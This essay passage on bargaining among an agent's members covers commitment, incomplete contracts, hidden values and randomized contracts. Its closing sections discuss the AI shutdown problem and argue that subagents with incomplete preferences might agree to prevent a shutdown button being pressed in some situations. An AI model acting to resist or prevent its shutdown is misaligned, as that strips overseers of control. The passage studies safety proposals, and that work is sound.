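Chadefaux acknowledges that some sources of strength, such as knowledge and experience, are hard to hand over, and that others can't be divided finely enough for a precise trade. Resources may also provide both benefits and power, so a side can't give up one without the other. He shows that under these conditions war can occur even without a jump in power if the two sides discount the future differently. Fearon had assumed that they discount it equally. A declining side wants a large share now to avoid being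 weak later, and a rising side that cares mostly about the present won't give up that much now. An impatient A may likewise refuse to give B enough of the new units to keep B safe.

### Nobody to enforce the promise

Two firms with a similar problem could sign a contract and rely on a court to enforce it. According to the Coase theorem, parties who can write enforceable contracts at no cost will agree on whatever maximises their joint gain, regardless of who owns what at the start. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, Acemoglu (2002) argues that rulers and citizens don't do the same because the state enforces contracts, and no outside body can force the state to keep its own. Experimenters have since tested this idea in the laboratory.

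A ruler who keeps power can't commit to restraint. Handing over power in return for a pension doesn't solve the problem, because the ruler then can't make the citizens pay. Similarly, A could let B control all 16 units in return for a promise of 10, but A would then be the one relying on a promise.

In each period of Acemoglu's model, citizens decide how much to invest, and the ruler then decides how much to take. If promises don't bind and nobody's behaviour depends on the past, the ruler takes everything he can. The citizens foresee this and switch to less productive work that he can't tax. If either side could commit, both could be better off.

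When the ruler and citizens deal with each other repeatedly, the citizens can partly make up for the lack of a court by threatening to stop productive investment for good if the ruler ever takes more than agreed. Suppose cooperation brings the ruler extra revenue worth a fifth of what full investment produces. The threat then supports full investment if he values revenue in the next period at least 80% as much as revenue in this one. If he also has a 10% chance of losing power each period, the minimum rises to about 89%. Acemoglu adds that checks and balances help, since a ruler whom citizens can remove has less to gain from taking more than agreed.

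B could similarly threaten to veto all later expansions if A reopens an even split. But B can withhold only future growth, while the citizens can cut off most of what a greedy ruler would otherwise collect. A gains 4 units in every later period by moving from 8 units to 12, so the threat works only if B's continued cooperation is worth at least that much to A. The threat fails once no worthwhile expansions remain. If the members know which expansion will be the last, they can foresee that A will reopen the division after it, so B may refuse that expansion and perhaps the earlier ones too.

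### Growing in small steps

If a big expansion shifts too much power at once, the members could try expanding gradually, with B free to stop the expansion at any point. Suppose they go from 10 units to 16 in three equal steps, and B's share falls evenly from a half to a quarter.

| Total | B's share | B holds | A holds | Smallest share that gives B 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
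| 12 | 5/12 | 5 | 7 | 41.7% |
| 14 | 1/3 | 4.67 | 9.33 | 35.7% |
| 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 12 | 31.3% |

B has no reason to object to the first step, which leaves it with 5 units. The second step would leave B with 4.67, so B vetoes it and growth stops at 12. Between 12 and 14, the total would grow by a sixth but B's share would fall by a fifth, and any fall of more than a seventh leaves B worse off. Growing in steps still helps A, which ends up with 7 units instead of the 5 it would have had if the only proposal had been a single leap to 16, which B would have vetoed.

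Expanding in smaller steps does not get the total to 16 either. If the members add one unit at a time and B's share falls along the same line, B holds about 5.04 units when the total reaches 11. The next step would leave B with 5, less than it already has, so it refuses and growth stops. For the total to reach 16, A would have to offer B better terms at each step and then keep to them, which is the same promise it couldn't make for a single large expansion.

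Research on war also gives reason to doubt that gradual change is safe. Krainin (2015) found that slow but persistent shifts in power can cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. B's veto is similarly delayed, coming at the second step instead of the first.

*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) reaches a more hopeful result. It models players who divide a surplus repeatedly, with each agreed division becoming the starting point for the next, so players who look ahead may refuse concessions even at the risk of a breakdown. But if they are patient and can commit at low cost, there are also equilibria in which almost none of the surplus is wasted. Growing in steps may therefore work much better for members that already have a low-cost way to commit.

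A more serious problem with the table is its assumption that B can keep its 5 units once the total reaches 12 by refusing further expansion. B's veto covers only expansions, so it can't stop A from demanding a new division of the existing 12 units. A now holds 7 of them and may be strong enough to insist. Any loss would leave B with less than the 5 units it started with, so if B foresees this, it will veto the first step and the composite will stay at 10.

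Fearon's results suggest that this danger is greatest when small differences in resources have a large effect on power. A roughly equal division may then last, but once the division moves far enough from equality, each concession makes the next one harder to resist. Moving from 5 each to 7 for A and 5 for B might be enough to start a series of such concessions. If power responds only weakly to resources, A's advantage may level off, although B could still end up with less than 5.

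Fearon conjectured that if both sides must agree to any change in the border, a division will last as long as neither side would rather fight than accept it. B would therefore want a veto over redivision as well as over expansion. Even a veto over redivision would protect B only while A preferred respecting it to fighting, and every step that strengthens A makes fighting more attractive to A.

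## Why the split may be impossible to fix today

Suppose now that A would keep any promise it made, however strong it became. B could then safely vote for the expansion in return for 8 of the 16 units. The two can easily agree on this split because both can count units, both know that 16 are coming, and an even split helps each of them however much it values a unit. Many real expansions lack at least one of these conditions, and then even members that always keep their word may be unable to agree on a division beforehand.

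### When nobody can describe what will be divided

Suppose the expansion is a research project that will produce discoveries. An even split has no obvious meaning for a discovery that only one member can use, and the members can't list every possible discovery in advance.

Grossman, Hart and Moore's theory starts from contracts with gaps of this kind. When a contract doesn't specify how to use an asset, the asset's owner decides. Economists call this right to decide a residual control right. The power plant in the coal example could protect itself by buying the mine, since it could then order cleaner coal and replace a manager who refused. But the manager, now an employee, would need the plant's permission to try a cheaper way of mining, and the plant could demand part of the savings in return. The manager would then have less reason to look for improvements. Buying the mine also wouldn't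 help the plant much if nobody else could run it, because the manager could demand a much higher salary.

Hart points out that the theory also needs an investment that the parties can't put in a contract. If location were all that mattered, the mine could pay the plant in advance for building next door, to compensate it for the later hold-up. But the plant may also need to install a boiler that burns this mine's coal efficiently, which is harder to specify. Similarly, A can repay B up front if B contributes 4 units to an expansion, but the members may not be able to agree on what to repay if B contributes effort or ideas.

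### Contracting on payoffs instead

Maskin and Tirole (1999) identified a tension in this account in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*. The plant's owners supposedly can't foresee that ash will matter, yet they can estimate how much hold-up will cost them, or they wouldn't know to build elsewhere. If they can forecast payoffs that well, they can write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details later. The members of a composite agent could likewise agree that each will receive something it values at 8 units, whatever the research project discovers.

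The members then need a way to establish what each discovery is worth. They may know this about each other, but whoever enforces the settlement may not, and each member has a reason to lie. Maskin and Tirole proposed a contract with a procedure that makes lying unprofitable.

Hart describes a version for the mine. Suppose clean coal costs the manager 4 to produce, but she says 6 because a higher cost entitles her to a higher payment. The plant can challenge her by naming the true figure, 4. She must then pay a large fine to a third party and decide whether to supply the coal at 5, halfway between the two figures. She can't recover the fine by refusing, so she sells and earns a profit of 1. The sale proves that she lied, because if her cost had been 6, she would have lost money at 5 and refused. The plant receives her fine as a reward. If she had refused, the plant would have had to pay an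 equally large fine for a false challenge. Foreseeing this, the manager tells the truth and nobody pays a fine.

Maskin and Tirole proved that, under fairly general conditions, parties who can commit to such a procedure do as well as if they could describe every future event. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, adds that the parties may still do worse than they would if an enforcer could observe everything they do. For example, if nobody can check how hard B worked on the project, even a perfect description of every possible discovery may not make B work hard.

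### Releasing each other from a promise

Even members that keep every promise can agree to release each other from one, and this can defeat the procedure. The fine for a false challenge has to go to an outsider, because if the other party received it, that party would have a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. But just before paying the outsider, the two parties would both do better by cancelling the contract and sharing the money. If they expect to do this, the fine no longer gives them a reason to be honest.

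Hart and Moore (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, had already concluded that the freedom to write a new contract severely limits what such procedures can achieve. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, modelled parties who know that only one of many possible trades will turn out to be worth making. As the number of possible trades grows, the best long-term contract does no better than waiting to agree on a trade until the parties know which one to make. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, answered Maskin and Tirole with a similar model.

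Maskin replied that these results depend on the parties being indifferent to risk. If they dislike risk, the procedure can replace the fine with a coin toss in which the challenger either pays or receives a large sum. The other party gains nothing on average, so it has no reason to force a toss, but the challenger wants to avoid one. For example, a challenger that has 100 units, and whose utility is the square root of its wealth, would find a toss for 60 units as bad as a certain loss of 10. A computer could toss the coin the moment a challenge failed, leaving no time to renegotiate.

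Hart admits he is uncomfortable with the assumptions his side needs: that both parties are indifferent to risk, that they can't involve outsiders, and that they can always renegotiate after the procedure ends. But eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's paper, he knew of no real contract that used their procedure, and he concluded that real parties are not fully rational. Maskin also suspects that people can't forecast payoffs as well as his procedure requires, and suggests that limited rationality might explain why contracts have gaps. In a survey of the field, Tirole (1999) discusses the same tension between rationality and the costs of writing contracts.

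This debate makes it harder to attribute a veto to the members' inability to describe the future. To veto because of the later division, B has to forecast its payoff, and that forecast is most of what it would need to contract on payoffs. However, a rough forecast may be enough for a veto, since B might be confident of ending up with less than 5 units without being able to say what any particular discovery would be worth to it. The inability to describe the future therefore seems most likely to block a settlement when the members can foresee a bad result but little of how it will happen.

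If the obstacle is that members can't describe future discoveries in advance, they should find it easy to agree on how to divide a discovery once they have it. If they agree on its value but can't prove it to anyone else, the obstacle is verification instead.

### When adding terms makes bargaining harder

Contracts also omit events that the parties could easily have described. Few contracts in 2020 covered a pandemic, and Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) see no sign that parties have rushed to add pandemic terms since. Their paper *More is Less* suggests that every extra term gives the parties another precedent to argue from. When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, each party bases its demands on whichever precedent suits it best. A party that gets less than it feels entitled to then does only what the contract requires, which hurts the other party.

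Suppose a small job costs a seller 6 and is worth 10 to a buyer. Splitting the gain evenly gives a price of 8. If each party feels entitled to three quarters of the gain, the seller thinks a fair price is 9 and the buyer thinks it is 7. They settle on 8, and both feel slightly cheated.

Now suppose their contract had already set a price of 45 for a big job that costs 40 and is worth 50. If the small job comes up instead, the seller can use that price as her starting point. The small job costs 34 less, which brings the price down to 11. Its gain is also 6 smaller, at 4 instead of 10. The seller thinks she should bear only a quarter of that difference, so she asks for 9.5. The buyer thinks she should bear three quarters of it and offers 6.5. Their ideas of a fair price are now 3 apart instead of 2, and no other price for the big job would have prevented this.

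In the reverse case, where the contract sets a price of 8 for the small job and the big job comes up, the term does no harm, because the parties' ideas of a fair price differ by 5 with or without it. But a vague term that covers many different jobs can cause arguments even between parties who agree that every gain should be divided equally, because each can pick a different job as the precedent.

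In this model, parties with similar ideas of fairness do better to leave such terms out, since they can easily agree later. Parties with very different ideas should include whatever they can, because they would argue just as much without the extra precedents.

The theory depends on people feeling cheated and acting on it. Partners in a firm certainly do this, but a member that cares only about its own payoff would have no such grievances. For these members, the main drawback of adding terms is probably the effort of working them out. If grievances are the problem, members will cite different parts of an existing agreement as precedents for the same unplanned event.

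### When members hide what they want

Suppose next that the members can describe everything, but each member's values are secret. *Withholding and damage in Bayesian trade mechanisms* (Manea and Maskin, 2023) gives a small example of the trouble this causes, shown here with the numbers doubled. A owns land that is worth either 1 or 6 units to A and either 2 or 8 units to B. For each member, the two values are equally likely. B should get the land unless it is worth 6 to A and only 2 to B. Either member can refuse to take part, and nobody else will contribute any units.

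If the land is worth 2 to B, B gets it half the time, so it will pay at most 1 on average. If the land is worth 8, B always gets it. But B could pretend the land was worth only 2, pay 1 and still get it half the time, for an average gain of 3. B will therefore admit the true value only if it gains at least 3 by doing so, which means it will pay at most 5. Since the two values are equally likely, B pays at most 3 on average.

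If the land is worth 6 to A, A gives it up half the time, so it needs an average payment of at least 3. If the land is worth 1, A always gives it up. But A could then claim that it was worth 6, receive 3 on average and give it up only half the time, for an average gain of 2.5. A will admit the lower value only if it gains at least 2.5 that way too, so it needs a payment of at least 3.5. Across the two cases, A needs at least 3.25 on average, but B will pay at most 3. No procedure can close this gap and still always give the land to the member who values it more.

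The best available procedure sometimes leaves the land with the member who values it less. If the land is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, B gets it only 80% of the time, which makes lying less tempting for both. The average loss is 0.05 units out of a possible gain of 2.5.

Suppose a buyer and a seller are indifferent to risk and their values for an object are independent. Each value can fall anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved that no procedure can then always give the object to whoever values it more while keeping both parties honest, leaving neither expecting a loss, and using no outside money. The result covers every way of bargaining, because a mediator could ask the parties for their values and then carry out the strategies they would have used.

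The loss can be larger than in the land example. If the buyer's and seller's values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 on average for them to trade whenever the buyer values the object more. That is as much as trading is worth on average. Without that money, the best they can do is trade only when the object is worth at least 1/4 more to the buyer. They can do this by each naming a price and trading at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. A seller who values the object at 0.4 then asks for about 0.52, and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they fail to trade, although both would have gained from a price of 0.5. On average, the parties obtain about 84% of the possible gains.

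Members of a composite agent face the same problem when they can misreport how much they value a resource. B might claim that its 5 original units are worth 7 to it to try to get better terms, and A might understate what the expansion is worth. If both do this, they may reject an expansion that would have helped both.

The theorem requires doubt about whether the trade is worth making. If the land were always worth more to B than to A, they could fix a price between the two ranges and neither would need to reveal anything. An even split of the 16 units likewise still works, because each member gains 3 units however much it values them. Hidden values are more of a problem when an expansion requires a member to give up something whose worth the others can't judge.

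The theorem has other limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the object is worth 1 or 4 to the seller and 0 or 3 to the buyer, with equal odds. A fixed price of 2 then leads to a trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. Manea and Maskin cite research showing that the problem eases when ownership is spread among the parties at the outset. Agreeing before anyone learns its own values also helps. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found procedures that always give the object to the party that values it most without outside money, although a party that already knows its own value may expect to lose by taking part. Members that signed up before learning their values, and kept to the agreement afterwards, could use such a procedure.

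Members of a single agent may be able to inspect one another more closely than two firms can, so they could hide less. When hidden values are what prevents agreement, expansions with large gains tend to go ahead while those with small gains fail. A member's stated needs may also rise when the others have more to offer. A member that lowers its demands once the others can see its true values was probably exaggerating.

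### When nobody knows who will gain

Even honest members might not know which of them an expansion will help. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) studied this problem under majority voting in *Resistance to Reform*. In a version of their example with 100 voters, a trade reform helps an industry that employs 40 and hurts one that employs the other 60. Twenty of those 60 will move to the growing industry and also gain. In all, 60 voters gain 0.2 each and 40 lose 0.2 each, so a majority would support the reform if everyone knew how they would fare.

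But the 60 voters in the shrinking industry don't know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one in three chance of gaining 0.2 and a two in three chance of losing 0.2, so each expects to lose about 0.07. All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails, even though none of them is averse to risk.

Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. Suppose the growing industry starts with only 10 voters. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 each and 70 will lose 0.067 each. Each of the 90 expects a small gain and votes for the reform. Once the 70 losers find out who they are, they can repeal it at the next vote. But the good reform in the first example stays rejected, because voters learn who gains only after a reform passes. Fernandez and Rodrik concluded that uncertainty about who will gain favours the status quo. They cite Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where authoritarian governments opened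 up trade against the wishes of businesses that later became the policy's strongest defenders.

Ciccone disputes this conclusion in a 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*. He shows that in Fernandez and Rodrik's own model, some reforms become permanent only because voters were uncertain. Suppose a worker can earn 4 more by changing industry, but has to spend 2 on training before she discovers that moving will cost another 3. If she had known the total cost of 5, she would have stayed put and opposed the reform. Once she has paid for the training, moving gains her 4 and costs only 3 more, so she moves and wants to keep the reform. The losers may therefore be too few to repeal it. Ciccone adds that if voters know only how the gains and losses are distributed, they approve exactly those reforms whose total gains exceed their total losses.

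### The same uncertainty under unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, uncertainty about who will lose can help an expansion pass. Suppose an expansion will give two of three members 3 units each and take 3 units from the third. If each member is equally likely to be the loser, each expects to gain (3 + 3 − 3)/3 = 1 unit, and all three accept. Once they know who will lose, that member vetoes the expansion. Under majority rule, it would pass in both cases.

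In general, uncertainty about who will gain can't block an expansion that would have passed unanimously without it. If no member will be worse off, a member that doesn't know which outcome will be its own won't lose under any of them. Uncertainty can only allow more expansions to pass, provided that the members have correct beliefs about the possible outcomes. Members may also disagree about the odds, which affects what they choose to settle in advance.

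The three-member example assumes that the members are indifferent to risk, or nearly so. Suppose each starts with 5 units and will end up with either 8 or 2. A member that values its holding at the logarithm of the number of units would consider this gamble as good as 5.04 units for certain, so it would only just accept. If it started with 4 units and would end up with either 7 or 1, it would veto.

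The example also assumes equal chances. A member indifferent to risk accepts if its chance of losing is at most half. If new evidence raised B's chance of losing to 60%, B would expect to lose 0.6 units and would veto, even though it might still win.

Private knowledge can prevent agreement sooner. Suppose the third member, C, secretly finds out whether it will be the loser. C vetoes if it will lose, so the expansion can pass only if the loser is A or B. If A and B realise this, they know that if the expansion passes, each has an even chance of gaining or losing 3 units. Their expected gain falls from 1 unit to zero, and either would veto if even slightly averse to risk.

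The members could avoid relying on ignorance if the winners could compensate the loser. If each winner paid the loser 2 units, every member would have a net gain of 1, and they could agree to this before or after learning who would lose. Without such payments, they have to vote before they find out, and the loser must have no way to stop the expansion later. If undoing the expansion requires unanimity, the winners can block any reversal. But if each stage of the expansion needs a new vote, the loser can veto the next stage as soon as it learns that it is the loser.

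So if a veto appears when the members learn who will lose, and the expected total stays the same, the veto is evidence of this cause. If B would accept the same terms from a partner that couldn't go back on them, the likely cause is instead the shift in power described earlier.

| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The members can't describe the outcomes in advance | They agree easily on how to divide each outcome once it arrives |
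| An enforcer can't check the outcomes | The members agree on what happened but can't prove it to anyone else |
| Extra terms create rival precedents | The members cite different terms when something unplanned happens |
| The members hide their values | Expansions with small gains fail, while those with large gains go ahead |
| The members don't know who will gain | Votes change when they learn who will lose, even if the total stays the same |

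## Choosing what to settle in advance

If none of these obstacles is present and the members will keep any settlement they make, they can agree to any expansion that raises the total and choose how much of the later division to settle beforehand.

### Why an acceptable split exists

Let *T* be the total after the expansion, and let *a* and *b* be the status quo payoffs of A and B. If *T* is greater than *a* + *b*, the expansion creates a surplus of *S* = *T* − *a* − *b*. If each member receives its status quo payoff plus *S*/2, both are better off and neither has a reason to veto.

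In the running example, the surplus is 16 − 10 = 6 units, and each member gets 5 + 3 = 8. If A had started with 3 units and B with 7, the same rule would give them 6 and 10. With *n* members, each gets its status quo payoff plus *S*/*n*.

Conversely, if *T* is less than *a* + *b*, every division leaves at least one member below its status quo payoff, because giving every member at least that payoff would take more than *T*. So members that can make settlements only need to veto expansions that lower the total.

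The proof is short because its assumptions do most of the work.

- Each member cares only about its own units. If their goals clash, as with the farmland and forests earlier, both may need more than half of the gain to come out ahead, and then no split helps both.
- The members can divide the total as finely as they like. If the 16 units come in two unbreakable blocks of 12 and 4, whoever expects the smaller block will refuse. A coin toss for the blocks can solve this, since each member then expects 8 units on average.
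- They agree that the total will rise, and each knows what the others would get by refusing. A member that expects a total of only 9 sees no acceptable split, and hidden payoffs bring back Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem.
- They can describe the deal in terms that both understand. *Partial Awareness* (2018) proves that two traders can write a contract that captures all the gains from trade even if they are unaware of some things that matter to them, provided neither strictly prefers one object to another without being aware of some way in which the two differ. But both must be aware of the same properties. Otherwise, neither may be able to propose the contract that both need.
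- Nobody can do better by leaving. Suppose three members with 5 units each could expand together to 24, but any two could break away and expand to 20. Each pair would insist on 20 of the 24 units, and no split gives all three pairs that much.
- Reaching the settlement costs less than the surplus. Haggling that uses up 6 units leaves nothing to share.

### Shares, minimums and payments

B has 5 units now and expects 4 from a 3 to 1 division. A settlement only has to make up that difference of 1 unit, so the members don't have to settle on 8 units each.

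The simplest form is a fixed share. B needs at least 5 of the 16 units, or 31.25%, however much bargaining power A has by then. This works best if the members are sure of the total. If the total reaches only 12, B's share is worth 3.75 units, and B would have done better to refuse. If totals of 12 and 20 are equally likely, B would still accept 31.25% if it values units linearly, but would want about 31.8% if it values its holding at the square root of the number of units.

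With a guaranteed minimum, the members agree that B will end up with at least 5 units and leave the rest to later bargaining. B then has no reason to veto, however badly it expects that bargaining to go. The risk falls on A, which has to cover any shortfall. If the total came to 9, A would be left with 4, so A may want a minimum as well. The members can honour two minimums of 5 only if the total is at least 10.

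Both of these forms require B to wait for its units. A could instead pay B when B casts its vote. B would have to spend the payment at once, because anything it saved would still be there for A to claim a share of later. Suppose A pays *t* units, B spends them on its own goals, and the expansion still brings in 6 units. The members then have 16 − *t* units to divide, and B gets a quarter of them. B accepts if

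*t* + (16 − *t*)/4 ≥ 5

which means that *t* must be at least 4/3. At that price B gets 1.33 units now and 3.67 later, while A ends with 11.

A payment in advance can fail if B has a lot to lose and A has little to pay with. Suppose A starts with 3 units and B with 7, and A will be strong enough to leave B only a tenth of the later stock. If A pays *t* in advance, B ends up with *t* + (16 − *t*)/10. For this to be at least 7, *t* must be at least 6, which is twice what A has. If A paid all 3 of its units, B would end up with only 4.3. Yet A would gain from paying 6, because it would end up with 9. A could borrow the missing units against its later share, but the lender would then depend on A's promise, and members that trust each other's promises don't need to pay in advance.

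B could also keep some resources under its own control. If it kept its original 5 units and the expansion went ahead as planned, it would get a quarter of the other 11 as well, for a total of 7.75. But the expansion may need B's units. Suppose each unit in the common stock grows to 1.6 units and each unit outside it stays the same. If B withholds *x* units, it ends with

*x* + 1.6(10 − *x*)/4

and it needs to withhold 5/3 units to reach 5. The total is then 15 instead of 16, and A gets 10 instead of 11. Separate control thus wastes a unit in this example, but B never has to hand over the units it withholds.

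The table sets each form at the lowest level B would accept if it were sure the total would be 16, and shows what B would get if the total turned out differently. In the last row, "total" means what the members would have had if B had withheld nothing.

| Settlement | B gets if the total is 12 | If it is 16 | If it is 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/16 of the total | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 |
| A quarter, but never less than 5 units | 5 | 5 | 6 |
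| 4/3 units in advance, then a quarter of the rest | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 5/3 units under B's own control, then a quarter of the stock | 4.17 | 5 | 6.67 |

A B that is worried about a disappointing expansion should ask for the minimum. A more hopeful B should ask for the share.

### Agreeing on a whole policy

The members can also agree on a policy, which fixes what they will do in each situation that might arise. Supporters of geometric rationality, the approach based on products, illustrate this with a couple deciding where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job offer in California. He would like California much better than either city, and Alice likes it about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta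 if it doesn't, because Bob gains so much in the likelier case that Alice gets her preference in the other.

Choosing the option with the highest product of Alice's and Bob's values can lead to this plan, as in this invented example. Suppose Alice values Atlanta at 4 and Boston and California at 2 each, while Bob values Atlanta at 1, Boston at 4 and California at 9. Without California, the product is 2 × 4 = 8 for Boston and 4 × 1 = 4 for Atlanta, so Boston wins. With an 80% chance of California, going to Atlanta otherwise is worth 2.4 to Alice and 7.4 to Bob on average, and the product is about 17.8. Going to Boston otherwise is worth 2 to Alice and 8 to Bob, and the product is 16. A sum with equal weights would favour Boston in both cases.

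The couple's choice violates the independence axiom, a standard principle of decision theory under which mixing the same chance of California into both options should not change which is better. The violation would not lead them to regret their plan if the offer fell through, or to pay a penny to swap Atlanta for Boston, because Bob would already have had his side of the bargain in the form of a good chance of California.

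B can therefore accept a policy that includes a division it would veto if that division were proposed alone. Suppose the next opportunity is equally likely to suit A's skills or B's, and the members agree that whoever it suits will take 12 of the 16 units. Each then expects 8 units on average. B must give up its veto before learning whose skills the opportunity suits. If it suits A's, B may be tempted to go back on the deal, as Bob may be when he hears that there is no job.

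### When members disagree about the odds

Alice and Bob agree that the chance of an offer is 80%. If they disagreed, they could both gain from a kind of bet. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, works out how such bets affect two players, such as two companies or states, that build a machine to act for both. The players have different goals and beliefs about the world. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change its own beliefs because of it.

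Critch looks for policies that are Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other. If the players have the same beliefs, these are the policies that maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem. If their beliefs differ, the machine has to judge each player's prospects by that player's own beliefs, and multiply each player's starting weight by the probability that the player gave to what the machine has observed. The weights therefore shift towards the player that better predicted those observations.

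Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thinks some event has an 80% chance while B thinks it has a 40% chance. If the event happens, the products of weight and probability are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for B, so the new weights are 2/3 and 1/3. If it doesn't happen, the products are 0.1 and 0.3, so the new weights are 1/4 and 3/4.

The proof uses an imaginary coin. If it lands one way, the world works as A believes and only A's goals count. If it lands the other way, the same is true for B. The chances of the two results are the starting weights. A policy is Pareto optimal if it is the best policy for someone who doesn't know how the coin landed. Such a person would treat each observation as evidence about how it landed, and the updated chances are the new weights.

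In the running example, if both members value their holdings at the logarithm of the number of units, they divide the total in proportion to their weights. A then gets 10.67 of the 16 units if the event happens and 4 if it doesn't, while B gets 5.33 or 12. By their own forecasts, A finds this as good as about 8.8 units for certain and B about 8.7, so both prefer the bet to an even split of 8 units each.

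The gain can be larger. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between another Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't do this, because it ignores the cake's colour. It always halves the cake if Alice's weight is between a third and two thirds, and otherwise it always gives the whole cake to the same person.

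Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee that both members will agree to a policy, because a policy that serves only A is also Pareto optimal. Critch points out that his theorem doesn't account for what each player could get by walking away. The members would therefore need to add something like a guaranteed minimum, especially since the weights can shift a lot. If A wins two bets at the odds above, it has four times B's weight, and B's share of the 16 units falls to 3.2. After ten wins, the ratio is 1,024 to 1.

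B should also check whether it disagrees with A because A has seen evidence that B hasn't. If so, B would do better to ask for the evidence than to bet. Critch suggests that players might trade some of their weight for such information. Critch and Russell think that making the hidden bets in a contract explicit could help negotiations succeed, as long as the parties still uphold the contract after the bets are settled.

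### Trading away the vetoes

The forms of settlement described so far all require the members to divide something. But in *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that members with vetoes can gain from a contract even when they share one indivisible pizza.

The two diners from earlier are called John and David. John blocks the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks the one from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the obvious contract, each would give up his veto, but David would lose too much anchovy if that is often what they have to begin with.

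Suppose John and David have a 40% chance of starting the evening with mushroom and a 60% chance of starting with anchovy, and that they can then make first one swap and then the other. If both keep their vetoes, they keep what they started with, which is worth 1.4 to John and 2.2 to David on average. If both gave up their vetoes, they would always end up with pepperoni, which is worth 3 to John but only 2 to David, so David would refuse.

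Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and David gives up his with a probability of 40%. The diners now always reach anchovy and go on to pepperoni 40% of the time. They still end up with anchovy 60% of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom in the other 40%. The contract is worth 1.8 to John and 2.6 to David, a gain of 0.4 for each.

John and David draw the random number as soon as they sign the contract. If David keeps his veto, they always end up with anchovy, and John expects less than he did without a contract. If David loses his veto, they always end up with pepperoni, and David expects less. In this example, one of them will always regret signing once he knows the result of the draw.

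In the general argument, Wentworth and Lorell call a system's preferences strongly incomplete if it prefers one option to another but has no preference between either of them and some third option, as with pepperoni, mushroom and anchovy. A randomised contract can then always make the better option more frequent and the worse one less frequent, without changing how often the third occurs. If a system's preferences are not strongly incomplete, its options fall into groups that it can rank from worst to best, and numbering the groups gives it a utility function. So the members can keep finding worthwhile contracts until they behave like a single utility maximiser.

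A and B are in much the same position as the diners. Both prefer 8 units each to 5 units each. B vetoes the move from 5 each to a division that gives A 12 and B 4, and A would veto a later move from that division to 8 each. If B gives up its veto over the expansion and A gives up its veto over an even split, they have a settlement. A's concession can be uncertain. If A gives way with probability *q*, B expects 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*) units, which is at least 5 if *q* is at least a quarter.

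Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. The diners think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. This is odd, though it might describe preferences that a designer, evolution or a training process shaped beforehand. If the diners disagree about which trades they will be offered, they may find no probabilities that suit them both, although they could bet with each other or buy insurance. If the value of a topping changes as they learn more, they may need to commit to a policy instead of a fixed ranking.

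Most economists deny that real markets behave like a single agent. The argument implies that, if they are right, traders are missing contracts that would benefit all of them, and anyone who arranged those contracts could take a cut. Wentworth and Lorell ask why these economists haven't become rich by doing so.

### Can an agent keep its incomplete preferences?

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay partly because of a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for the shutdown problem, which is to design a useful AI agent that doesn't resist being switched off. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues recommend training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent works well however long it runs, but it chooses at random between running for a longer and a shorter time, so it has no reason to give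 anything up to delay its shutdown.

These preferences are strongly incomplete. The agent prefers a good long run to a bad long run but has no preference between either one and a short run. If Wentworth and Lorell are right, it has an incentive to fill in the gaps that make it safe. One member might care about what happens if people press the shutdown button, and another about what happens if they don't. The two might agree to get the button pressed in some situations and to prevent it in others. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that safety proposals can't rely on incomplete preferences unless someone finds a way around their argument.

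Thornley's side replies that the problem comes from the veto rule, not the incomplete preferences, because the rule makes the diners refuse anchovy even when pepperoni is coming next. An agent that looks ahead could instead follow the Caprice Rule, under which it never makes a series of trades if another available series would be at least as good for every member and better for one, and chooses arbitrarily among the rest. It would then avoid getting stuck with mushroom while still having no preference between anchovy and pepperoni. An agent that can't look ahead may get stuck, but it won't know what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. A far-sighted designer could still shape a short-sighted agent, but a designer who wants gaps in the agent's preferences can choose to keep them.

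Critics object that agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Defenders of the rule answer that an agent can treat a trade as a lottery over whatever it might lead to. The agent may have no preference between that lottery and what it has now, in which case neither choice is a mistake. But they concede that an agent loses nothing, by its own standards, if it gains a preference where it had none. So the agent may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete, even if nothing pushes it to complete them.

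Petersen gives a more formal version of the reply in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. Under his rule, an agent chooses only among plans that are acceptable to it now and were not strictly beaten earlier by another such plan. He proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and that it never has to choose against its own preferences.

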